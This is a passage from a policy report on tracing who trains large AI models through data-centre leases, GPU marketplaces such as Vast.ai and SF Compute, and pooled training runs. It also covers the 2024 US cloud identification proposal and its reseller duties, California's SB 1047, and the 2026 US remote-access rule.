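DayOne moved faster than any of the governments. On 24 November, the day after the blacklisting, it began telling its lenders that it was cutting ties with Speedmatrix, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. It plans to end the relationship formally within 90 days. The same people said that DayOne needed to break with Megaspeed to persuade investors to reconsider its prospects, and ChinaTechNews.com's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports that it had paused its plans to go public. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, has reportedly replaced Megaspeed as a tenant.

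The blacklisting didn't require this. It restricts the supply of goods and technology to Megaspeed, and the published account of it mentions no order for landlords to end leases or tell their banks who their tenants are. But other US pressure was growing. Days earlier, Commerce had issued its remote-access rule, under which it expects data centres to look into who owns and controls their customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that data-centre owners were examining tenants like Megaspeed more closely as a result.

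Like the bank that lent to Lingmeixin, DayOne's lenders have reason to care whether a tenant will pay. A bank can ask questions before it lends and refuse the loan if it doesn't like the answers, whereas a regulator usually needs a legal basis for its questions. The public learned about the 18 megawatts because people familiar with DayOne's talks with its banks told Bloomberg.

But once DayOne has ended the lease, its banks have little reason to ask whose work was running on the servers. Ending the lease may even make that harder to find out. Speedmatrix will have to move, sell or switch off its servers, and an investigator who knew they were at DayOne will have to find them again. DayOne can keep its old power bills, but billing meters probably don't take readings often enough for an investigator to detect training.

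The notice period is also long enough for a lot of computing. At full power for 90 days, the 10,800 chips that DayOne's space could hold would provide about 23 million chip-hours, or roughly 8 × 10^25 operations, which is eight times the European Union's threshold. Nobody has reported that Speedmatrix or its customers are training anything there. Investigators have until about the end of February 2027 to match serial numbers to server assignments while the machines are still in place.

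## GPU marketplaces and training runs pooled from many suppliers

Megaspeed's customer list is hard to get, but one company holds all of it. A GPU marketplace involves far more parties. Vast.ai advertises more than 120,000 users and hundreds of chip owners, and a rental there can last minutes or months. In a *pooled run*, many owners lend their chips to train one model, and there may be no paying customer. Both arrangements spread the records much more widely than the chains described so far, although both currently involve much less compute.

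### A rental on Vast.ai, step by step

Vast.ai calls the owner of a machine a *host*. A host opens an account used only for hosting, completes an identity check, signs a hosting agreement and installs Vast.ai's software on the machine. The machine then appears on the marketplace as one or more offers, each with a type of GPU, a price and an end date. A host with eight GPUs in one machine can rent them out together, in smaller groups or individually.

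The renter then filters the offers by GPU, price, location and reliability, and accepts one. This creates a contract between the renter and the host that fixes the price and end date. The marketplace has more than 10,000 listings, and its search page shows only some of them, chosen partly at random.

One machine can serve several renters. In an example from Vast.ai, a host with four A100 GPUs rents out two of them from 5 January at $2 an hour each, then rents out the other two to a different client from 1 February at $2.50. A power meter on that machine would measure both clients' power use together, so even the chips' owner couldn't use it to tell which client was training a model.

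The renter's software usually runs in a *container*, a closed-off environment on the host's operating system with its own files, processes and network connections. To start one, the renter picks a template that specifies which software to load and which commands to run first. Containers keep renters apart but protect them less from the host, who controls the machine. In its *Security FAQ*, Vast.ai warns that security varies a lot between hosts and advises renters to encrypt sensitive data.

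Renters prepay at least $5, and Vast.ai deducts charges by the second. When the balance runs out, the rented machines stop. Renters can pay by card through Stripe or in cryptocurrency. Vast.ai handles the billing and passes the earnings on to the host.

The cheapest rentals are *spot* capacity, which the seller can take back at short notice. Vast.ai calls these interruptible and auctions them. The highest bidder's job runs while the others wait, and anyone paying the full on-demand price displaces them all. Renters save 50–80% this way, according to Vast.ai's FAQ on *rental types*. A training job can survive interruptions if it regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model and resumes from there. If it resumes on another host's machine, the job appears as short, unrelated rentals in several owners' records, and only Vast.ai's records show that the same account paid for them all.

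### What Vast.ai and the chips' owner know

Vast.ai knows much more about the owners of chips than about the people who rent them. A company that wants *datacenter status* must supply its owners' government-issued IDs, proof of business registration, the data centre's address, and a contract or invoice linking the company to the building. Vast.ai also records each company's ownership structure and source of funds, according to *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*. These checks resemble the ones Avellar and Grunewald want chip exporters to run on high-risk buyers.

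A renter can start with a verified email address and a payment. Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists names, addresses, phone numbers and payment details among the information it may collect. Users can decline to provide any of it, though they may lose access to some features. This suits a business whose renters worry about strangers seeing their data, but it makes a cross-check harder, because the renter is the one who may have trained a model.

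Payment records can identify some renters. Vast.ai says it never sees card numbers, so an investigator would have to ask Stripe or the bank for the cardholder's name. A cryptocurrency payment may not be linked to a name at all. *Vast.ai Documentation* also includes a command for transferring credit to another user's account, so the person who paid may not be the person who used the chips, though the transfer should leave a record linking the two accounts.

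Vast.ai also keeps a dated history of the IP addresses each account has connected from, which users can retrieve with the command *show ipaddrs*. It can produce a renter's invoices for any period and a host's earnings from each machine, so it can compare the two sides of a rental. Under its *Privacy Policy*, it may look for people using several accounts. Vast.ai says it may hand over personal information if a government agency requests its cooperation, a looser condition than the one in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI.

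Vast.ai keeps personal data for as long as the account exists, and keeps some of it longer to prevent fraud or meet legal requirements. Deleting a rental immediately destroys its data on the host's machine. A year later, an investigator could probably establish how many hours an account had bought, but not what the renter had trained. The host's machine may still have the software package the renter loaded, because hosts' machines store packages to speed up later rentals. But thousands of people use the same standard packages, so a package would rarely identify anyone.

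The host can see which of its GPUs are busy, how much power they draw, how much data they exchange and when each contract ends. It has no established way to message a renter, and it doesn't need to know the renter's name because Vast.ai handles the payment.

Renters don't learn much about hosts either. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that Vast.ai gives each data centre an ID but tells customers only which country the company behind it is in. An honest developer that trained a model there could therefore name Vast.ai to a regulator but not the company that ran the chips, so it couldn't follow a rule that made developers report compute by hardware operator.

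### SF Compute: an exchange that runs its own machines

SF Compute began as an AI lab that bought too large a cluster and had to sublease it or go out of business. It now builds and operates clusters for investors who own the chips and lets its customers resell time they don't need.

Each order on SF Compute specifies the number and type of servers, the rental period, and the highest price the buyer will pay or the lowest the seller will accept. SF Compute's trading system matches compatible orders, so buyers and sellers don't choose each other. The order book is public but omits participants' identities. One sample order is for eight H100s over three days at up to $17.42 an hour for the server, or about $2.18 per chip-hour.

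Attribution is easier on SF Compute than on Vast.ai because SF Compute both signs up the customers and runs the machines. It can match an account to a server without asking another company or the investors who own the chips, who may know nothing about the customers.

Resale doesn't break the link either, as long as it happens on the exchange. In a simplified version of an example in SF Compute's *Sell unused compute time*, a customer owns 5 servers for 14 days (1,680 server-hours) and sells 3 of them for a 3-day holiday (216 server-hours). SF Compute moves the 216 hours from the customer's account to the buyers' accounts, leaving the customer with 1,464. It can split the sale into pieces as small as one server for one minute, so the 216 hours could in theory go to 12,960 buyers. A regulator would still get the right total for each account, which is the information reseller C didn't supply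 in the four-contract example when it was outside the regulator's reach.

SF Compute reported in September 2026 that its customers recovered an average of 25% of their purchase cost by reselling compute. If they resold at about the price they had paid, roughly a quarter of the hours they bought went to other buyers. A regulator that counted only original purchases would overstate what those customers used.

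SF Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025) bar customers from reselling capacity elsewhere or giving outsiders access. The ban is hard to enforce because a customer can give someone else the login to a rented machine. The terms also require every user, including each member of a company's team, to apply for an account. SF Compute's *Get current account information* describes a record of each account's identity-verification level and whether its owner has submitted a "KYC-B" form, presumably the version for businesses. But the company declines to guarantee its customers' identities. Customers promise that they aren't on a US blacklist, or owned by or acting for anyone who is.

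SF Compute also has more freedom to investigate than CoreWeave has under its contract with OpenAI. Its terms allow it to monitor its marketplace and its customers' data for compliance, and to suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken them. A customer spending billions can negotiate limits on monitoring, while one that buys a few servers online has to accept standard terms. Providers may therefore have the most power to investigate small customers, which are the least likely to have trained a very large model.

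### The largest clusters on offer in 2026

The chips in a large training run have to exchange data quickly, so a marketplace with thousands of scattered machines can't normally combine them into one cluster. The table gives the largest connected clusters that three companies advertised in 2026, and how long each would take to reach the main reporting thresholds on H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Offer | GPUs | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
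|---|---|---|---|
| Runpod, available immediately | 64 | 12 years | 124 years |
| Runpod, on demand | 200 | 4 years | 40 years |
| Vast.ai, custom cluster | 500 | 19 months | 16 years |
| Runpod, reserved | 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| SF Compute, long contract | 16,000 | 18 days | 181 days |

The table assumes 500 GPUs for Vast.ai, which offers "tens to hundreds of GPUs" in *Built for Your Biggest Workloads*. For SF Compute, which offers contracts for thousands of servers over several years, it assumes 2,000 servers with eight GPUs each. Runpod, a GPU cloud company, advertises more than 200 GPUs on demand and more than 10,000 on reservation, but doesn't make clear whether one customer could have all 10,000 in a single cluster. Newer Blackwell chips would cut all the times in the table by about 60%.

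Customers can get much more by signing a contract than they can get online within minutes. SF Compute sells virtual machines online, but in mid-2026 these did not yet have the fast network connections that large training runs need. Customers who needed those connections had to contact the company, according to SF Compute's *GPU clusters*. Vast.ai also arranges clusters only on request, and SemiAnalysis was unable to try one.

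Egan and Heim expect big customers to deal with a sales team, and this holds for marketplaces too. A run of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost at least $13 million at SF Compute's lowest advertised price of $1.92 per GPU-hour. Someone at SF Compute would know who the customer was. A company that rents 16,000 GPUs through a marketplace is much like a neocloud customer for reporting purposes, and a regulator could give the marketplace the same duties as a neocloud.

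### How pooled training works

Pooled training is meant to work without a single cluster. In ordinary training, the chips constantly exchange results over special cables inside one building. Over home internet connections, which are hundreds or thousands of times slower, they would spend most of their time waiting.

There are two main ways around this. Each participant can train its own copy of the model and only occasionally combine its changes with everyone else's. Or the organisers can split the model into stages and give each participant one, so that each machine passes its partial results to the next. This second method, called *pipeline parallelism*, lets people with small GPUs help train a model that wouldn't fit on any of their machines. *Agora* (2026) combines it with a method that compresses the data sent between machines by a factor of about 100.

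For a pooled run, outsiders can usually estimate the compute with the rule of thumb used earlier for the European Commission's example:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Tokens count each time the model processes them, and for models like Kimi K3 only the active parameters count. The formula leaves out failed attempts and later fine-tuning, so it underestimates the total work behind a model.

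In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 10^12 tokens using chips from participants it had approved. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the training took an estimated 6 × 10^22 operations, or 0.6% of the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

*Covenant-72B* (March 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. The run was substantially larger, in both model size and compute, than any previous run on globally distributed machines. It was also *permissionless*, meaning anyone could join without approval, whereas INTELLECT-1 and another pooled run, Psyche Consilience, allowed only listed participants.

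Training a model the size of Covenant-72B takes about 4.3 × 10^23 operations per trillion tokens. INTELLECT-1 was trained on one trillion tokens, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model of about the same size as Covenant-72B, was trained on two trillion. If Covenant-72B used a similar number, its training took between 4 × 10^23 and 9 × 10^23 operations. It would have needed about 23 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations.

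*Agora* reports on a smaller run from July 2026 that relied mainly on hardware in people's homes. The run trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, over 40 days on 500 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. It used 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, and a few machines run by the organisers.

| Run | Year | Who could contribute chips | Training compute | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
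|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | Approved participants | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | Anyone | 4–9 × 10^23, assuming 1–2 trillion tokens | 4–9% | 0.4–0.9% |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | Anyone | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Pluralis-8B used very little compute by commercial standards. About 19 H100s could have done the same work in 40 days for around $34,000 at SF Compute's lowest price. The 25,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could have done it in about 43 minutes. The run had 330 participants, and at the same average contribution, reaching 10^25 operations in 40 days would have taken about 128,000.

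The hardware figures for Pluralis-8B are consistent with the formula. If all 330 contributors had stayed for the whole run, each would have needed to average about 2.3 × 10^13 operations a second, roughly a quarter of the peak speed of an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. Contributors came and went, so those present must have averaged more, but the total is still plausible. A precise check would require knowing which GPUs took part and for how long.

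### Checking strangers' work

An organiser that lets anyone join can't assume participants are honest or competent. Some may send useless results because their machines are faulty or because they want credit for work they didn't do. *Covenant-72B* calls its participants "trustless peers", meaning the system shouldn't depend on trusting them.

An organiser can test a contribution without knowing who sent it. For example, it can apply a participant's changes to a copy of the model and see whether the model then predicts new text better. An improvement is good evidence that somebody did useful training, but the test doesn't measure how many operations the training took or identify whose chips were used. A participant could be using its own gaming PC, a machine rented on Vast.ai or its employer's servers.

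*Agora* reports that its model's error rate fell along nearly the same path as in a centralised comparison run, even though some machines failed during training. This suggests that the combined work was sound, but it is only weak evidence about any one contributor's work.

The organiser of a permissionless training run can test whether each contribution improved the model without knowing who made it. A regulator cross-checking the run needs to know how much compute went into the model and who was responsible. A well-run project could therefore have excellent quality control but no record that identifies its suppliers.

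### Who the developer is when anyone can join

Prime Intellect is the developer of INTELLECT-1 under the usual definition, because it decided to train the model and chose who took part. The other contributors supplied compute.

The definition is harder to apply to Pluralis-8B. The organisers built the system, set up the run and ran some of the machines, so they made the decisions about training. But Agora is meant to let anyone contribute compute and share the result. If contributors end up with the same rights to the model as the organisers, nobody controls it in the usual sense. With pipeline parallelism, a contributor may hold only one stage of the model, which it could not use alone.

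Treating every contributor as a developer would make little sense. The average contributor to Pluralis-8B supplied less than 10^20 operations, so a 10^25 threshold wouldn't cover any of them individually. The definition from Casper and colleagues, which combines organisations in a formal partnership, wouldn't help much either, because people who join a run by installing software haven't formed a partnership with each other.

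The most workable rule is to treat whoever sets up the run as the developer, even if they give up control of the finished model. The organisers know the number of parameters and can count the tokens, so they can calculate the total compute without invoices from every participant. The rule would fail if the organisers were anonymous, or if a loose group made decisions together and no member accepted responsibility. A government could then look for the people who published the software or paid for the organisers' machines, but they might be in several countries.

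When contributors rent their chips, the provider's customer isn't the developer. Suppose someone rents 64 GPUs from Runpod for a month to take part in a permissionless run. The measurements would correctly show that the GPUs were training a model. But if a regulator asked Runpod which customers were training models, it would get the name of the contributor, who may know very little about the project, and not the organiser's name.

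An open pooled run partly makes up for this by being public. Its organisers have to advertise for participants, and if they publish the model's size and the number of tokens, anyone can calculate the compute. A developer that wanted to hide a run would more likely invite a few trusted partners, as in INTELLECT-1, but keep the project secret.

### Are marketplaces too small to matter?

Marketplaces and pooled runs currently account for very little of the compute that reporting thresholds are meant to cover. Clusters that customers can rent online are far too small for a run of 10^25 operations, and the largest pooled run probably used less than a tenth of that. A regulator with limited staff could reasonably start with hyperscalers and neoclouds.

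Pooled training is growing quickly, though. On the assumptions above, Covenant-72B used 7 to 14 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had about 16 months earlier, which is growth of 4 to 7 times a year. If that continued, a pooled run would pass 10^25 operations between mid-2027 and spring 2028, and 10^26 between mid-2028 and late 2029. This is a rough projection from two runs, one with an assumed token count, and growth could easily slow if organisers can't find enough participants. Pluralis-8B, which came later, was smaller than both. Leading developers' models will also keep growing, so pooled runs may remain far behind them even if they pass a fixed compute threshold.

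The Covenant-72B model performed about as well as models of similar size trained in ordinary clusters, according to *Covenant-72B*. The comparisons weren't fully controlled, because the models were trained on different data and different numbers of tokens. Two of the comparison models were versions of LLaMA-2 from 2023. The result is good evidence that training over the internet works at this scale, but not that it can produce a model close to today's best.

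A single developer could also use these techniques to hide a run. Checking how a customer's servers are connected, as Heim and colleagues suggested, becomes less useful as developers learn to train over slow connections. A run of 10^25 operations in 90 days would take about 3,200 H100s, or fifty clusters of 64. Each seller would record about 138,000 chip-hours, only 2% of the threshold, and charge about $265,000 at $1.92 per chip-hour. In practice the developer would need more chips, because pooled training wastes some chip time. The run would still look like the work of fifty ordinary customers unless someone added up the accounts.

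Marketplaces could matter sooner for the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate the model's trial answers can work separately and tolerate interruptions, which suits cheap spot capacity. Suppose a developer used 9.5 × 10^25 operations on a hyperscaler's cluster and then 5 × 10^24 on marketplace machines for reinforcement learning. California counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26, so the total would reach it. The marketplace work would need about 3.5 million H100-hours, or 1,600 chips for 90 days, and the developer could spread it over many hosts and accounts. The hyperscaler's records would be accurate, but they would cover only the operations on its own cluster, which fall just below the threshold.

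Providers that try to detect training on their own servers may also have to change their methods. A machine in a pooled run exchanges training data with strangers' machines over the internet for weeks, so a classifier that treats low internet traffic as a sign of training could misclassify it as a server answering users' questions.

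## The 2024 US proposal on identifying cloud customers and foreign resellers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to collect far more from foreign customers than the verified email address and payment that Vast.ai requires to start renting. The companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same. The notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), is the only detailed US text that explicitly puts duties on resellers.

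The proposal combined orders from two presidents. President Trump's order of January 2021 called for identity checks to counter foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can trace them. The Commerce Department wrote that foreign resellers made such attacks easier because they might not track who their customers were. President Biden's 2023 order on AI extended the checks to those resellers and added reports on foreign customers' large training runs. The proposal therefore covered anyone abroad renting a small server, as well as those training large AI models.

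### Who would count as a provider, reseller or customer

The proposal covered *infrastructure as a service* (IaaS), meaning computing on which customers can install and run their own software. Commerce expressly included bare-metal servers. A company like Approaching.AI, which sells only a model's output, would probably not be covered, because its customers can't install anything.

| Term | Definition in the proposal | Who or what it leaves out |
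|---|---|---|
| US provider | Any US person that offers IaaS, including US resellers | Foreign subsidiaries of US companies |
| US product | IaaS that a US person owns, or that runs on US territory | Foreign-owned servers abroad |
| Foreign reseller | A foreign person with an IaaS account for supplying IaaS to a third party | Foreign companies that sell only their own capacity |
| Customer | Whoever contracts with a provider for an account | The customer's own clients |
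| Beneficial owner | An individual who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25% of it | Parent companies and small shareholders |

These definitions would have excluded the best-documented chains. Indosat, an Indonesian company, owned the racks in Jakarta that INF Tech used, so it wouldn't have had to identify anyone. Identification also wouldn't have been required for the chips that Megaspeed bought for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. CoreWeave, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, so each seller could normally have stopped checking after confirming that its customer and the customer's beneficial owners were US persons.

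### What a provider would have to collect

Each provider would need a written *customer identification programme*, a procedure for finding out who its foreign customers are. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), a page in a database of AI laws unrelated to the pooled-training system of the same name, reproduces the regulation. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect:

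- the customer's name, address and place of incorporation, and the places from which it would use the service
- the names of its beneficial owners, and the same identifying details for each of them
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number

The provider would also log the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought collecting them would be too burdensome.

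The provider would then check these details against documents or by other means until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Its programme would have to set out when to refuse, restrict or close an account it couldn't verify. Customers would also have to tell the provider when they added a beneficial owner.

Providers would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, wanted a maximum of 90 days because stored personal data attracts thieves. Under a 90-day limit, if a developer closed its account after training and released the model four months later, the provider could have deleted the records before there was a reported figure to check them against.

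Every year, each provider would certify its programme to Commerce on a form listing its number of customers, the number of foreign accounts it hadn't verified, its tools for detecting large training runs and its foreign resellers. The form didn't cover how much capacity each reseller bought, so Commerce would know that a company resold compute but couldn't separate the resold hours from the company's own use.

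### Reports on large training runs

A provider would have to report to Commerce within 15 days if it knew that a foreign person was using its service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, or that the arrangement could lead to such training. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider couldn't avoid the duty by ignoring the signs. Commerce set no compute threshold and planned to publish the technical conditions later.

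The report would give the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also describe the customer's training and cybersecurity practices. This one document would contain nearly everything needed for a cross-check.

The form didn't ask for chip-hours. A provider could calculate the number of operations from its own invoices or copy the customer's estimate, and Commerce might not be able to tell which it had done. If the provider copied the estimate, its report would not be an independent check on the developer's own declaration.

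### How the duties would pass along a chain

Take the four-contract example again, and suppose that B is an American cloud company, C is a foreign reseller, and both developer D and its affiliate E are foreign. The duties between B, C and E would work like this:

1. Before supplying C, B would make sure that C had a written identification programme, and would notify Commerce.
2. C would collect E's details, verify them and keep the file.
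3. Each year B would gather information about C's programme and certify it to Commerce. If Commerce asked for a copy of the programme, B would have ten days to supply it.
4. If E trained a large model, C would report this to B within 15 days, and B would pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.
5. If B received evidence that C had no working programme, it would take steps to close C's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that C hadn't fixed the problem.

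If C failed to submit training reports, B would first warn C and ask for proof of compliance, then suspend service until C gave adequate assurances. B could face a civil penalty of $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The proposal relies on B's ability to cut off service because Commerce might struggle to reach C directly. B wouldn't see C's ordinary customer files and would learn E's name only through a training report.

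Linking E to D would still be difficult. C would have to name E's beneficial owners, but Commerce defined these as individuals. If D were a company with many small shareholders, C's file might name one of E's directors and never mention D. The training report would also have to name the "ultimate beneficial owner", which the regulation didn't define separately. If one person controlled both companies, B's report on D and C's report on E could name that person, and Commerce could then add the two together.

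C might also not realise it had anything to report. Suppose Commerce had set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The duty depended on the size of the model, so it would apply to both parts of D's run. But C would see only E's 6 × 10^25 operations and could reasonably conclude that the model was too small.

#### A US reseller

If C were American, it would count as a provider itself and would report E's training directly to Commerce. It would also need its own programme, though if it were only a reseller, it could adopt its supplier's programme by agreement. B's duties would mostly end once B had established that C and its owners were US persons.

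This gives the duty to the company that has the customer's name. But the certification form listed only foreign resellers and had no place for a reseller to name its supplier. Commerce could have learned from C that E was training a model and still not known that B ran the servers, so it wouldn't have known whose server measurements to check.

Commerce also didn't know how many American resellers there were. It estimated that the proposal would affect 25 companies if there were no resellers, and up to 1,837 if it counted every telecommunications reseller in the country.

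#### Two foreign resellers in a row

Now suppose C is foreign and sells to a second foreign reseller, F, which sells to E. In the preamble, Commerce described a foreign reseller as someone with an account "with a U.S. IaaS provider". F has an account only with C, so on this reading F is just C's customer. C would verify F and its owners, and nobody would have to verify E.

The regulation itself left out those words. It also applied to providers that "enable, or otherwise allow" foreign companies to resell their products. On this wider reading, B would have to make sure that F had a programme too, although B had no contract with F and might never have heard of it. B could do this only by making C impose the same terms on its own resellers, and nothing in the proposal required C to do so. A final rule could have closed the gap with one sentence requiring each reseller to pass the duties on.

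#### A lent account

Suppose instead that an American start-up lets E use its account for free. The start-up is the customer because it signed the contract. According to the preamble, a provider would have to verify a US person's account if that person added a foreign beneficial owner or resold any of the account to a foreign person, but the start-up has done neither.

The regulation was looser still, because once a provider had verified that the customer and its owners were US persons, the account would "not be subject to any other regulation in this subpart", with no exception for later resale. Read literally, this would exempt the account even from the training reports, which conflicts with the reporting duty's coverage of transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person". The drafters evidently knew that compute could change hands without an ordinary sale, since in one of Commerce's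 examples an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits.

Even if the reporting duty applied, the provider would first have to suspect something. The proposal would have required IP address logs only for foreign customers, so the provider wouldn't have had to keep the logs that might be the best evidence of the loan.

### The objections on resellers

Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024. The most detailed ones on resale came from trade associations whose members would have had to comply. These associations had reason to stress the costs, but they also know how the business works.

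The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centres and cloud providers, wrote that the owner of the infrastructure may have no reason to hold the end customer's contact or payment details. Resellers guard their customer lists, and handing them to a supplier would hurt their business. The proposal already addressed most of this by defining a customer as whoever signs the contract and leaving the reseller's files with the reseller. The objection is stronger for training reports, which would tell the supplier about one of the reseller's most valuable clients. The reseller could have sent those reports directly to Commerce instead.

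**What counts as resale.** The coalition also warned that almost any web service built on rented servers might count as a reseller. The requirement that customers be able to install their own software excludes most of these services, though the coalition thought the wording too vague to rely on. It proposed counting only resale that the provider had expressly authorised. This would simplify compliance, but it would exempt tenants that resell capacity in breach of contract, when the provider is especially unlikely to know the user.

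BSA wrote that providers can't see into a reseller's systems and so can't judge whether it is making a good-faith effort to prevent misuse. It therefore wanted Commerce to drop the duty to close accounts. The proposal required action only when a provider received evidence, and a provider can read a reseller's written programme without access to its systems. But the provider would also have had to "ensure" that the programme met the requirements, and to end the relationship if continuing it increased the risk of misuse. BSA had a good point that a provider couldn't easily know when it had done enough.

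The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) expected that providers would have to renegotiate their contracts with foreign customers and resellers. Commerce had offered up to a year to adapt. SIIA estimated that identity checks would cost $2.5 billion a year, based on the 5.2% of revenue that US banks spent on such checks and the industry's revenue of $48.6 billion. This assumes checks on the scale that banks carry out. A rule limited to customers who could train a very large model would involve far fewer checks, but Commerce's proposal had no such limit, so the complaint about its breadth was fair.

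Several commenters described ways to evade identity checks. SIIA pointed out that a third party could conceal an account's real owners. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) listed stolen identities, compromised credentials and disguised IP addresses. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, added prepaid cards and disposable phone numbers. These are good arguments about hackers, who need a few servers briefly, but they are weaker for a customer that needs 25,000 chips for months and has to negotiate a contract worth many millions of dollars. A shell company could still hide that customer's owners. BSA, despite its other objections, thought that know-your-customer rules could play an important role if they focused on the most capable models.

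BSA, SIIA and Voci argued that the training reports would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers can tell the government about customers without a subpoena, court order or warrant. The act has an exception for consent, so a provider could make consent a condition of large contracts, but BSA doubted that any of the act's exceptions fitted the proposal. It suggested that foreign customers report their own compute to the government and that providers only check that they had done so. That check wouldn't show whether the reported amount was correct, and BSA didn't explain who would do it when the customer rented through a reseller.

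SIIA wrote that a provider can normally see only how much compute a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. Voci therefore wanted Commerce to require reports only when a foreign customer used a set amount of compute on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as 10^26 operations in three months. This would be much easier to apply than a test based on what a model might do. He argued that without a time limit, the rule would also catch customers that slowly reached the same total doing other work. But a time limit would let a developer avoid reporting by training more slowly. The run in the four-contract example took 117 days and would have reached only about 7.7 × 10^25 operations in its first 90 days.

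Some objections concerned ordinary users. The Consumer Choice Center argued in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that the proposal threatened consumers and free speech. CCIA feared that foreign governments would demand the data resellers collected, or copy the rule to find dissidents and journalists. A high compute threshold would address much of this, since a journalist renting a small server would not reach it.

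The proposal would also exempt providers and resellers from the identity checks if they had an approved programme for deterring abuse. Commerce would consider whether they took part in a consortium to improve detection, an approach that the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) set out to develop. The exemption didn't cover training reports, so an exempt reseller would still have to name a foreign customer that trained a large model, even though it hadn't been required to verify the name.

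Amazon's cloud business warned that the rule could drive customers to foreign providers (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Later cases show that developers can find large amounts of computing capacity that isn't American-owned, though INF Tech's use of Indosat was unrelated to this proposal. If customers did move, Commerce would lose information about both the developer and the reseller.

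### What became of the proposal

Commerce never finalised the rule. AGORA lists it as proposed but not enacted, and FR Tracker's page on the rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), shows no final version.

The provisions most useful for attributing AI training, the duties on foreign resellers and the training reports, also lost their legal basis when Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order in January 2025. The revocation did not affect Trump's own 2021 order, which had told Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign customers, including any "lessee or sub-lessee". So Commerce could have continued with a narrower rule for American providers and their US resellers. It has instead relied on export controls, including its rule of November 2026, to regulate remote access to chips.

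### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would instead have placed duties on anyone operating a *computing cluster*, which the bill defined as machines joined by a fast network with a combined peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. The duties would have applied when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

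The operator would have had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to log IP addresses and access times, keep records of its compliance for seven years for the state's attorney general, and be able to shut down the customer's models. It would have had to repeat the assessment each time a customer came back for the same amount of compute.

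Unlike the federal proposal, the bill covered American customers, so operators would have had to ask them the same questions as foreign customers. It also exempted small customers. But it used the same minimum speed as Biden's 2023 order. The 25,000 H100s in the four-contract example don't reach that speed, so their operator would have had no duties under the bill.

The bill didn't mention resellers. An operator could have met its duty by identifying the reseller and asking whether the reseller itself intended to train a model, and the reseller could truthfully have said no. A reseller without its own hardware arguably didn't operate a cluster, so it might have had no duty to ask its client the same question. CoreWeave's file on the capacity that Microsoft rented and used to serve OpenAI could have contained only Microsoft's name.

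## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips

In practice, the rule replaced a 2024 proposal that would have put duties on companies that sell computing power. The new duties fall on companies that sell, ship or redeploy the chips. Since 19 November 2026, such a company has needed a US licence if it knows that its chips will give a large amount of computing power to customers from China and certain other countries. To find out, it may have to check who is at the end of the rental chain, not just its own customer.

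### Why renting was not an export

US export law covers goods, software and technical information that leave the country. In January 2009 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, concluded in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated software similarly. A company could let foreigners use a program hosted on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

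By 2026, the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company could rent thousands of H100s without a licence, but a seller needed a licence to supply it with even one. The bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement for advanced chips covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, after its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Framework had confused exporters, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). That month, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, described the cloud as "a largely unregulated channel" through which China obtained computing power.

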